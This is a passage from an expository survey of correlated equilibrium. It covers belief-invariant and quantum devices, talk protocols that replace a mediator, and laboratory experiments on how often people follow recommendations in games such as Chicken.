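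A mediator who learns both bits can make the players win every time. For example, the mediator can recommend A to both players unless both bits are 1, and in that case recommend A to player 1 and B to player 2. But player 2 can then infer from the recommendation B that player 1's bit is 1. A belief-invariant device avoids this by tossing a fair coin. If at least one bit is 0, the coin determines whether the device recommends A to both players or B to both. If both bits are 1, the coin determines which player is told A and which is told B. The players still always win, and each player's advice is A half the time whatever the bits are.

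Milchtaich (2013), in *Implementability of Correlated and Communication Equilibrium Outcomes in Incomplete Information Games*, uses the same pattern of play to show that a device may need information that it never reveals to the players. If neither player's message depended on the other's type, the messages would give each player a fixed plan for how to act given their own type, and no pair of such plans wins for every combination of types.

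### Entangled particles

Quantum mechanics allows something in between. Suppose a source prepares two particles in an entangled state and each player takes one. Each player measures their particle at an angle of their choice and gets heads or tails. *Quantum Game Theory* (Landsburg, 2011) describes the particles as pennies. Each penny lands heads half the time at any angle, and if the two angles differ by d, the results match with probability cos² d.

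Suppose player 1 measures at 0° on bit 0 and 45° on bit 1, while player 2 measures at 22.5° on bit 0 and −22.5° on bit 1. Both play A on heads and B on tails. The angles are 22.5° apart unless both bits are 1, so the players match with probability cos² 22.5°, or about 0.854. When both bits are 1, the angles are 67.5° apart, and the players differ with the same probability. So they win 85.4% of the time. Tsirelson's work from 1980 implies that no entangled state or choice of measurements can do better.

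The argument for 3/4 fails here because it assumes that each player has a definite action for the bit they didn't receive. The four possible measurements can be ordered as player 1's for bit 1, player 2's for bit 0, player 1's for bit 0, and player 2's for bit 1. The results of each neighbouring pair differ with probability 0.146. If all four results existed at once, the first and last could differ only when some neighbouring pair did, so they would differ at most 44% of the time. They actually differ 85% of the time. A player can measure a particle at only one of the two angles, and the measurement they didn't make has no result for the argument to use.

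None of these methods lets one player send the other a message. Player 2 gets heads half the time whichever angle player 1 chooses, and even if player 1 never measures. The belief-invariant device's advice to player 2 is also a fair coin toss, whatever player 1 reports. A shared signal doesn't depend on player 1's bit. In all three cases the players can discover the correlation between their actions only by comparing records, which takes ordinary communication.

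The three cases differ in what the players must reveal. The source of the particles doesn't receive the bits, just as a traffic light doesn't receive the drivers' destinations. The belief-invariant device that lets the players always win must receive both bits, and no known physical process can replace it. If the types are common knowledge, these distinctions disappear, and entanglement or a mediator can produce only ordinary correlated equilibria.

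### Games with conflicting interests

The players of the bit game want the same thing. Pappa, Kumar and colleagues (2014), in *Nonlocality and conflicting interest games*, combined it with the battle of the sexes, so that player 1 prefers to match on A and player 2 on B:

| | At least one bit is 0 | Both bits are 1 |
|---|---|---|
| **Both choose A** | 1, 1/2 | 0, 0 |
| **Both choose B** | 1/2, 1 | 0, 0 |
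| **They choose differently** | 0, 0 | 3/4, 3/4 |

Whenever the players would have won the bit game, their payoffs add up to 3/2, and otherwise both get 0. Their expected total is therefore 3/2 times the chance of winning, which gives these payoffs when they share equally:

| Device | Chance of winning | Payoff each |
|---|---|---|
| Best shared signal | 0.75 | 0.5625 |
| Entangled particles | 0.854 | 0.64 |
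| Belief-invariant advice | 1 | 0.75 |

With a shared signal, a player can get 0.75 only if the other gets 0.375, for example when both always choose A. Belief-invariant advice gives both players 0.75. Pappa and colleagues also played the game with pairs of entangled photons from a commercial source. The players' payoffs were 0.621 and 0.625, for a total of 1.246, while the total with any shared signal is at most 1.125.

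Auletta and colleagues extend the comparison to three players. Either exactly one player has bit 1 or all three do, and the four possible cases are equally likely. The players win if an even number of them choose B when there is a single 1, or if an odd number do when all three bits are 1. A win pays them 2 + ε in total, where ε is between 0 and 1, but some winning combinations split this unequally. No plan can meet all four requirements, because each of the six planned actions counts in exactly two cases, which makes the total number of Bs even, while the requirements make it odd. Shared signals therefore give an average of at most (2 + ε)/4 per player. With entangled particles, the players win every time and receive an average of (2 + ε)/3 each, so even a mediator who knew all the bits could not do better.

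They also turn the bit game into a routing problem. Two drivers each start from a place the other doesn't know, and each takes an upper or a lower road. Matching costs each driver 1.5 and differing costs 2, unless both have bit 1, when matching costs 2.5 and differing costs 1.5. Belief-invariant directions keep the cost at 1.5. With a shared signal, the drivers make the more costly choice in at least one of the four cases, so the average cost is at least 1.625. An app could give the better directions without revealing to either driver where the other started, but the app would have to know both starting places.

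Belief-invariant advice can also be easier to compute. When all players have the same payoffs, linear programming finds the best belief-invariant equilibrium in time polynomial in the size of the payoff tables, while finding the best correlated equilibrium is NP-hard. Auletta and colleagues leave open whether belief-invariant equilibria are still easy to find when players' interests conflict.

### Replacing the mediator by talk

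Players must be able to trust a mediator, whether the mediator knows every type or only draws private recommendations. They may be able to do without one by talking before they play, even if the talk has no direct effect on payoffs and binds nobody.

Two players cannot reproduce private signals through plain conversation. Vida and Forges point out that both players know every message they exchange, so talk can only do what a public signal does. Two drivers in Chicken can each name a random number at the same moment and use the sum to decide who goes, which gives them 3 each on average. They cannot reach the 10/3 each that the best private device gives.

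Bárány proved in *Fair Distribution Protocols or How the Players Replace Fortune* (1992) that four or more players can draw an action profile from a given distribution so that each learns only their own action. Laclau, Vida and Azacis describe a version of the method in *Unmediated communication in games with (in)complete information* (2024). For Chicken on the ring of four, the possible action profiles can be pictured as three numbered cards labelled "1 and 3 go", "2 and 4 go" and "nobody goes".

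1. Player 2 secretly picks a number and tells only player 4. Player 1 secretly picks a way to shuffle the numbers and tells only player 3. Applying the shuffle to the number gives the card, so nobody knows which card it is, and the draw is fair if either player picked at random.
2. Players 3 and 4 agree on a second shuffle that player 1 doesn't know. Through coded messages, player 1 learns the card's position after this second shuffle.
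3. Players 3 and 4 give player 1 a list that converts each position into Yield or Go for player 1 alone. The other players learn their actions in the same way, each with a different pair holding the key.

After the opening choices, two different players send each message, so if one of them lies, the receiver notices the mismatch immediately. To deal with liars, Laclau and colleagues have the players run eleven versions of the procedure in parallel, including four that each have one player who never sends anything. If somebody cheats, the others work out who it was and use the version in which that player stayed silent. The result also covers communication equilibria under a regularity condition.

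The method requires private channels between pairs of players, final messages that everyone sends at the same moment, and at most one player cheating at a time. It also requires rational probabilities, because a finite deck of cards cannot produce a probability such as 1/√2. *Achieving Irrational Correlated Equilibria without Mediator* (Wang, 2025) removes the need for rational probabilities when there are five or more players. Three of the players write the desired distribution as a mixture of rational ones and encrypt it, and the other two draw from the mixture without being able to read the result.

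With three players, cheating is harder to trace, so the threat of a bad equilibrium has to deter it. Ben-Porath's *Correlation without Mediation* (1998) shows that players can come arbitrarily close to a correlated equilibrium with rational probabilities if, for each player, the game has two Nash equilibria with different payoffs and the correlated equilibrium gives that player more than the worse one. *One Shot Public Mediated Talk* keeps a mediator but removes the private recommendations. The players send the mediator private messages, and a single public announcement is enough to produce any correlated distribution with rational probabilities.

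Two players need some extra tool. Ben-Porath lets them use urns or envelopes, and other researchers use cryptography, which works if the players' computing power is limited. Vida and Forges let the players see correlated private signals before they start to talk. The source of these signals secretly picks one round of the conversation to be the one that matters. In each round, the players exchange messages simultaneously and find out only afterwards whether that round was the one that matters. A player who cheats in any other round gets caught before learning anything useful. With this method, two players can reproduce essentially every communication equilibrium, although the source receives no information about their types. The conversation almost surely ends, but no fixed limit on its length works for every game.

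## Whether people follow shared signals

In theory, people follow a recommendation if they cannot gain by ignoring it. Economists have tested this by having volunteers play simple games for money, nearly always in pairs. A computer draws the recommendations with probabilities that everyone knows. When the recommendations come from a correlated equilibrium that improves on independent play, subjects typically follow between two-thirds and four-fifths of them. That is more than chance would produce, but often too few to raise their payoffs.

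### Partners who might not obey

Cason and Sharma (2007), in *Recommended play and correlated equilibria*, used a version of Chicken with these payoffs:

| | Second player yields | Second player goes |
|---|---|---|
| **First player yields** | 39, 39 | 9, 48 |
| **First player goes** | 48, 9 | 3, 3 |

The device told both players to yield with probability 0.25. Otherwise it told one to go and the other to yield, choosing each player equally often. If both obeyed, each would earn 31.1 on average, compared with 28.5 from a public coin and 21 in the mixed Nash equilibrium. According to Duffy and Feltovich, subjects followed about 80% of the recommendations and earned well above the mixed equilibrium payoff, though less than 31.1.

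The obedience condition for Yield is binding here, as it is for the best device in the Chicken game used earlier. A player who receives Yield expects the other to yield with probability 0.25/0.625 = 0.4, which gives both actions an expected payoff of 21. Even a little doubt that the other player will follow the signal can make going the better choice. If the other player follows each recommendation 80% of the time, they yield with probability 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.44. Going then has an expected payoff of 22.8, compared with 22.2 for yielding.

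Cason and Sharma found that subjects were reluctant to follow certain recommendations when playing against other people. Subjects did play the correlated equilibrium against robots that always obeyed, even in a control treatment in which other people received the robots' earnings. Concern for fairness should have led subjects to disobey in that treatment too, so Cason and Sharma conclude that people disobey because they cannot be sure what others expect and will do. Indifference alone doesn't explain the disobedience either, because the condition for Yield is just as tight against a robot.

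### Good and bad recommendations

People may follow a payoff-raising device for reasons unrelated to equilibrium. Duffy and Feltovich therefore compared four devices in a game of Chicken. Each player gets 7 if both yield and 0 if both go. If only one goes, that player gets 9 and the other gets 3. They ran 16 sessions with 12 subjects each, who changed partners from round to round and played 20 rounds with recommendations and 20 without. The instructions gave the device's probabilities and said that following it was optional.

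| Device | Both yield | Each with one goer | Both go | Payoff if all obey | Followed Go | Followed Yield | Actual payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 6.33 | 74% | 73% | 5.44 |
| Nash (public coin) | 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 6 | 57% | 78% | 5.65 |
| Bad | 0 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 4.8 | 48% | 63% | 5.18 |
| Very good | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0 | 6.8 | 51% | 61% | 5.35 |

In the mixed Nash equilibrium, players go 40% of the time and get 5.4 on average. A player who ignored the device and played this way would match a Go recommendation 40% of the time and a Yield recommendation 60% of the time, so these are the baselines for the table.

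The "very good" device is not a correlated equilibrium. A player who receives Yield knows that the other player has probably received it too, and so would gain about 1.4 by going. Subjects learned to ignore this device. In the last five rounds, they followed Yield only 54% of the time and Go only 23%, so they were not following signals just to please the experimenters.

The bad device is a correlated equilibrium, but it gives players lower payoffs than independent play. Subjects followed its signals only a little more often than chance. By the last five rounds, they followed Go signals more often than at first and Yield signals less often, with both rates at about 53%. Duffy and Feltovich infer that people are likely to follow a correlated equilibrium only if it improves on the available Nash equilibria.

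The good device changed what people did but hardly raised their payoffs. Subjects averaged 5.44, compared with 5.39 in rounds without recommendations. They would have averaged 6.33 if everyone had followed the recommendations. They crashed in 14% of games, even though the device never recommends that both players go. Duffy and Feltovich found no significant differences in average payoffs between the four devices.

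Even so, obeying the good device was in each player's interest. At the observed rates of obedience, a player who received Yield faced someone who would go about half the time, just as under full obedience, so yielding still gave a payoff about 0.5 higher than going. A player who received Go gained only about 0.7 by obeying, compared with 2 under full obedience, because the other player sometimes ignored a Yield recommendation. Under the bad device, other players' disobedience removed nearly all of the incentive to obey.

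Subjects were somewhat more likely to follow recommendations if doing so had paid off before, though past success explained little of their behaviour. Arifovic, Boitnott and Duffy modelled this kind of learning in *Learning Correlated Equilibria*. Their simulated players do not know the device's probabilities. Each player keeps a set of 180 strategies, which specify how often to follow the recommendation and what to do otherwise, and favours those that would have earned the most over the last two rounds. The model reproduced the behaviour of human subjects well in both this Chicken game and a battle of the sexes.

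### Public and private devices

With a public device, each player knows what the other has been told. *Following Recommendations from Public and Private Correlation Devices* (Bone, Drouvelis and colleagues, 2024) tests whether this matters, using a game in which a public and a private device are equally good. Both players get 14 if both yield and 2 if both go, and a player who goes alone gets 17 while the other gets 11. The public device tells one player to go and the other to yield. The private device does the same two-thirds of the time and otherwise tells both to yield. Players who obey either device average 14 each, compared with 13.25 in the mixed Nash equilibrium. Under the private device, disobeying either recommendation lowers a player's expected payoff by 3 if the other player obeys, so no obedience condition is binding.

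Each device had 48 subjects, who played 20 rounds in groups of eight with changing partners:

| Device | Followed Go | Followed Yield | Followed all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 69% | 88% | 78% |
| Private | 65% | 75% | 72% |

The devices differed significantly only for Yield. Disobeying it lowers a player's expected payoff by 9 under the public device, because the other player is certain to have been told to go, but by only 3 under the private one.

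Removing the indifference therefore did not make subjects obey reliably. They ignored about a third of the Go recommendations even when they knew the other player had been told to yield. Yielding is safer because it pays 14 or 11, while going pays 17 or 2. Going is better only if the other player yields more than 75% of the time. Under the private device, players who received Yield obeyed 75.4% of the time, so a player who received Go gained almost nothing by obeying. Bone and colleagues also suggest that some subjects may have wanted the equal outcome in which both yield.

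At these rates, if players disobeyed independently of each other, they crashed in about 9% of games with the public device and 13% with the private one. Their average payoffs would then have been about 13.0 and 12.5, both below the mixed Nash equilibrium payoff.

### Fairness or doubt

A traffic light is fair on average, but the driver who gets the red light still does worse. Anbarcı, Feltovich and Gürdal (2018), in *Payoff inequity reduces the effectiveness of correlated–equilibrium recommendations*, studied this kind of inequality with 288 subjects in Istanbul. In their games, two players each choose A or B, and both get 0 if their choices match. If they differ, the player who chose A gets the larger payoff, M, and the player who chose B gets the smaller payoff, n. A device recommends A to one player and B to the other, and each player is equally likely to be told A. Each subject played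 one of six such games for nine rounds without recommendations, nine with them, and nine in which one player decided whether the pair would receive them.

The table shows the results for the nine rounds in which everyone received recommendations. The last column gives the threshold M/(M + n). If the other player chooses A with a probability above this threshold, a player who cares only about money should follow a recommendation to play B.

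| Payoffs M and n | Followed B | Followed A | Trust needed to follow B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 and 1 | 41% | 92% | 93% |
| 10 and 1 | 47% | 87% | 91% |
| 7 and 1 | 58% | 91% | 88% |
| 10 and 4 | 67% | 94% | 71% |
| 13 and 7 | 79% | 87% | 65% |
| 10 and 7 | 84% | 92% | 59% |

Subjects nearly always followed A, but how often they followed B depended on the payoffs. Anbarcı and colleagues explain this by aversion to inequality. If a player loses α units of satisfaction for each unit by which the other's payoff exceeds their own, following B is worth n − α(M − n). A player who expects the other to choose A therefore follows B only if α is at most n/(M − n). This limit is 1/12 when the payoffs are 13 and 1, and 7/3 when they are 10 and 7.

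Doubt about the other player also predicts this ordering. The trust needed to follow B and the limit on α both depend only on the ratio of n to M, so they rank the six games identically. In the first two rows, players followed A slightly too rarely to justify that trust, so a selfish player did better on average by disobeying B. The experiment shows that unequal payoffs weaken obedience, but it does not show why.

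When subjects could choose whether their pair received recommendations, they asked for them 78% of the time. They then followed B more often in every game, for example 81% of the time instead of 58% when the payoffs were 7 and 1. But these rounds always came last, so experience may account for the difference. Anbarcı and colleagues also cite a 2017 study by Kurz and others, which found that it made little difference whether a device favoured one player in advance.

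*Nash vs. Coarse Correlation* (Georgalos, Ray and SenGupta, 2020) reports the only one of these experiments on coarse correlated equilibrium, and both explanations come up there too. The experiment used Moulin and Vial's three-action game with 5 in place of 7 in the payoff table. Two players who both commit to the device get 10/3 each on average, compared with 3 in the game's only Nash equilibrium. Most subjects still refused to commit and played the Nash equilibrium.

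Attitudes to risk do not explain this, because the same subjects preferred a lottery over the same payoffs to a sure payoff of 3 when no game was involved. Georgalos and colleagues got a very similar result when the lottery paid a pair of people, which counts against fairness as the main reason. They explain the refusal as a choice of the safer equilibrium, since committing is worthwhile only if the other player also commits. Fixed partners and larger gains from committing made no difference.

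### Signals that do not name an action

By the canonical representation, a device that names actions is as good as one that sends arbitrary symbols, provided players already agree on what the symbols mean. Duffy, Lai and Lim (2016), in *Coordination via correlation*, tested this equivalence with 214 students in Hong Kong, who played 60 rounds of the battle of the sexes with payoffs of 9 and 3. In some sessions, the computer publicly announced X or Y, the names of the two actions. In others it announced "@" or "#", and in the rest, nothing. Subjects played either with changing partners in groups of six or with the same partner throughout.

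| Announcement | Partners | Matched, all rounds | Matched, last ten rounds | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X or Y | Changing | 91% | 99% | 5.47 |
| @ or # | Changing | 58% | 67% | 3.48 |
| None | Changing | 55% | 60% | 3.29 |
| X or Y | Same | 86% | 88% | 5.14 |
| @ or # | Same | 92% | 100% | 5.49 |
| None | Same | 87% | 80% | 5.21 |

Players who follow the device perfectly earn 6 each on average, compared with 2.25 in the mixed Nash equilibrium. When partners changed, almost all subjects who saw the names of actions learned to follow them. Showing symbols instead was not significantly better than making no announcement. Five of the nine groups eventually agreed on what the symbols meant, but two of the five chose the opposite meaning from the other three.

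Pairs who stayed together hardly needed the device, since seven of the nine pairs that saw no announcement took turns at each player's preferred outcome. Most alternated every round, but one pair stayed with each outcome for about 30 rounds. Some pairs who saw symbols ignored them and took turns as well. Turn-taking gives the same average payoff as the device and a more even split, because a random device can by chance favour one player when the number of rounds is limited.

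### People as designers

Following a recommendation requires trust in the other player. Anufriev, Duffy and colleagues (2024), in *(Re-) Inventing the Traffic Light*, removed this requirement by having 100 students in California design devices that gave recommendations to robots, which obeyed whenever they could not gain by disobeying. Each student coloured each half of 24 balls either red or blue, which were the names of the two actions. The computer would draw a ball at random and give one half to each robot as its recommendation. Students earned money for a design only if the robots followed every recommendation, and they earned more when the worse-off robot's average payoff was higher. They had five attempts at each of five games.

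| Game | Found the best device | Why it is easy or hard |
|---|---|---|
| Battle of the sexes | 79% | The fair and efficient outcomes are Nash equilibria |
| Matching pennies | 73% | Independent coins are the only equilibrium |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 37% | The robots never follow advice to cooperate |
| Chicken, payoffs 0, 1, 5, 6 | 18% | Both may yield at most a third of the time |
| Chicken, payoffs 0, 2, 5, 6 | 30% | Both may yield at most half the time |

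In the two Chicken games, 93% and 96% of the students found at least one correlated equilibrium. Their devices tended to recommend mutual yielding less often than the obedience conditions allow. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, many students kept recommending cooperation, although each robot would always do better by betraying the other. Students could randomise and correlate recommendations without much trouble, but had difficulty when the fair and efficient outcome was not an equilibrium.

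### Correlated play without recommendations

In theory, players who use regret matching can reach the set of correlated equilibria by learning from their shared history, without any device. Duffy and Feltovich found little sign of this when partners changed every round. They measured the correlation between the two players' choices in 64 five-round blocks without recommendations, and only six of the correlations were significant at the 10% level, about as many as chance would produce.

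Friedman, Rabanal and colleagues (2022), in *On the empirical relevance of correlated equilibrium*, instead kept pairs together for long sequences of rounds. The first game was Chicken, with payoffs of 100 each if both go, 500 each if both yield, and 600 for the player who goes and 200 for the one who yields if only one goes. In one treatment, subjects saw each other's past actions and payoffs. In the others, they did not know each other's payoffs, but in some of these they saw what they would have earned by choosing differently, which is the information that regret matching uses. With this information, average play came close to one player going and the other yielding, the outcome that regret matching reached in the earlier worked example. In other treatments, many pairs settled on both yielding, which is not a correlated equilibrium of a single round but can be sustained when people meet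 repeatedly. Neither pattern matched the best private device, which would give each player an average of 433.

The second game was Moulin and Vial's version of rock, paper, scissors, whose only Nash equilibrium pays each player 100. Subjects mostly avoided matches, and their average play was close to an even mixture of the six profiles without a match, which pays 150. They responded strongly when another action would have paid more, as the theory assumes. Their average play is better evidence for correlated play without a device than the Chicken result, because no Nash equilibrium could have produced it.

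People may also expect correlation without a device to produce it. Anufriev and colleagues describe a 2022 experiment by Cason and others in which subjects predicted how other people would play. The subjects tended to expect the two players' actions to be correlated, even though the players had no correlation device.

### More than two players

The evidence on larger groups is thin. The earliest experiment on correlated equilibrium, by Moreno and Wooders in 1998, had three players. Duffy and Feltovich describe its game as a relabeled version of the one with two runners and a guard, so two players gain by acting together against the third. Subjects could send messages to one or both of the others before playing. The choices of the two allied players were highly correlated, and a correlated equilibrium described play better than the mixed Nash equilibrium. Friedman and colleagues mention a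 2019 experiment by Palfrey and Pogorelskiy, who found support for correlated equilibrium in voting games where members of the same party could talk to each other.

In both cases the correlation came from conversation. Economists have tested public random signals, which they call sunspots, on larger groups in laboratory markets and in a simulated bank run. According to Duffy and colleagues' summary of the market experiments, people use such a signal only if it pays to do so and its meaning is clear.

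Networks have received even less attention. *Social Network Coordination* (Zhang and Bolton, 2012) reports a coordination experiment in which players knew only their own direct connections. The experiment varied the network's density and the payoff from coordinating, but not the signals players shared. The literature reviews by Friedman and colleagues and by Anufriev and colleagues mention no experiment in which a device sends correlated recommendations to players on a network.

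The two-player results allow only a rough guess about behaviour on a network. Suppose each player on the ring of four independently obeyed the private device 73% of the time, about as often as subjects obeyed Duffy and Feltovich's good device. Each would earn about 5.7 on average, compared with 6.67 if everyone obeyed the device, 6 if everyone obeyed a public coin, and 5 from independent coins. A player told to yield would still earn as much on average from yielding as from going, because each neighbour would go with probability 1/2 × 0.73 + 1/2 × 0.27 = 1/2. It is unknown whether people on a ring would trust two neighbours as much as one partner.
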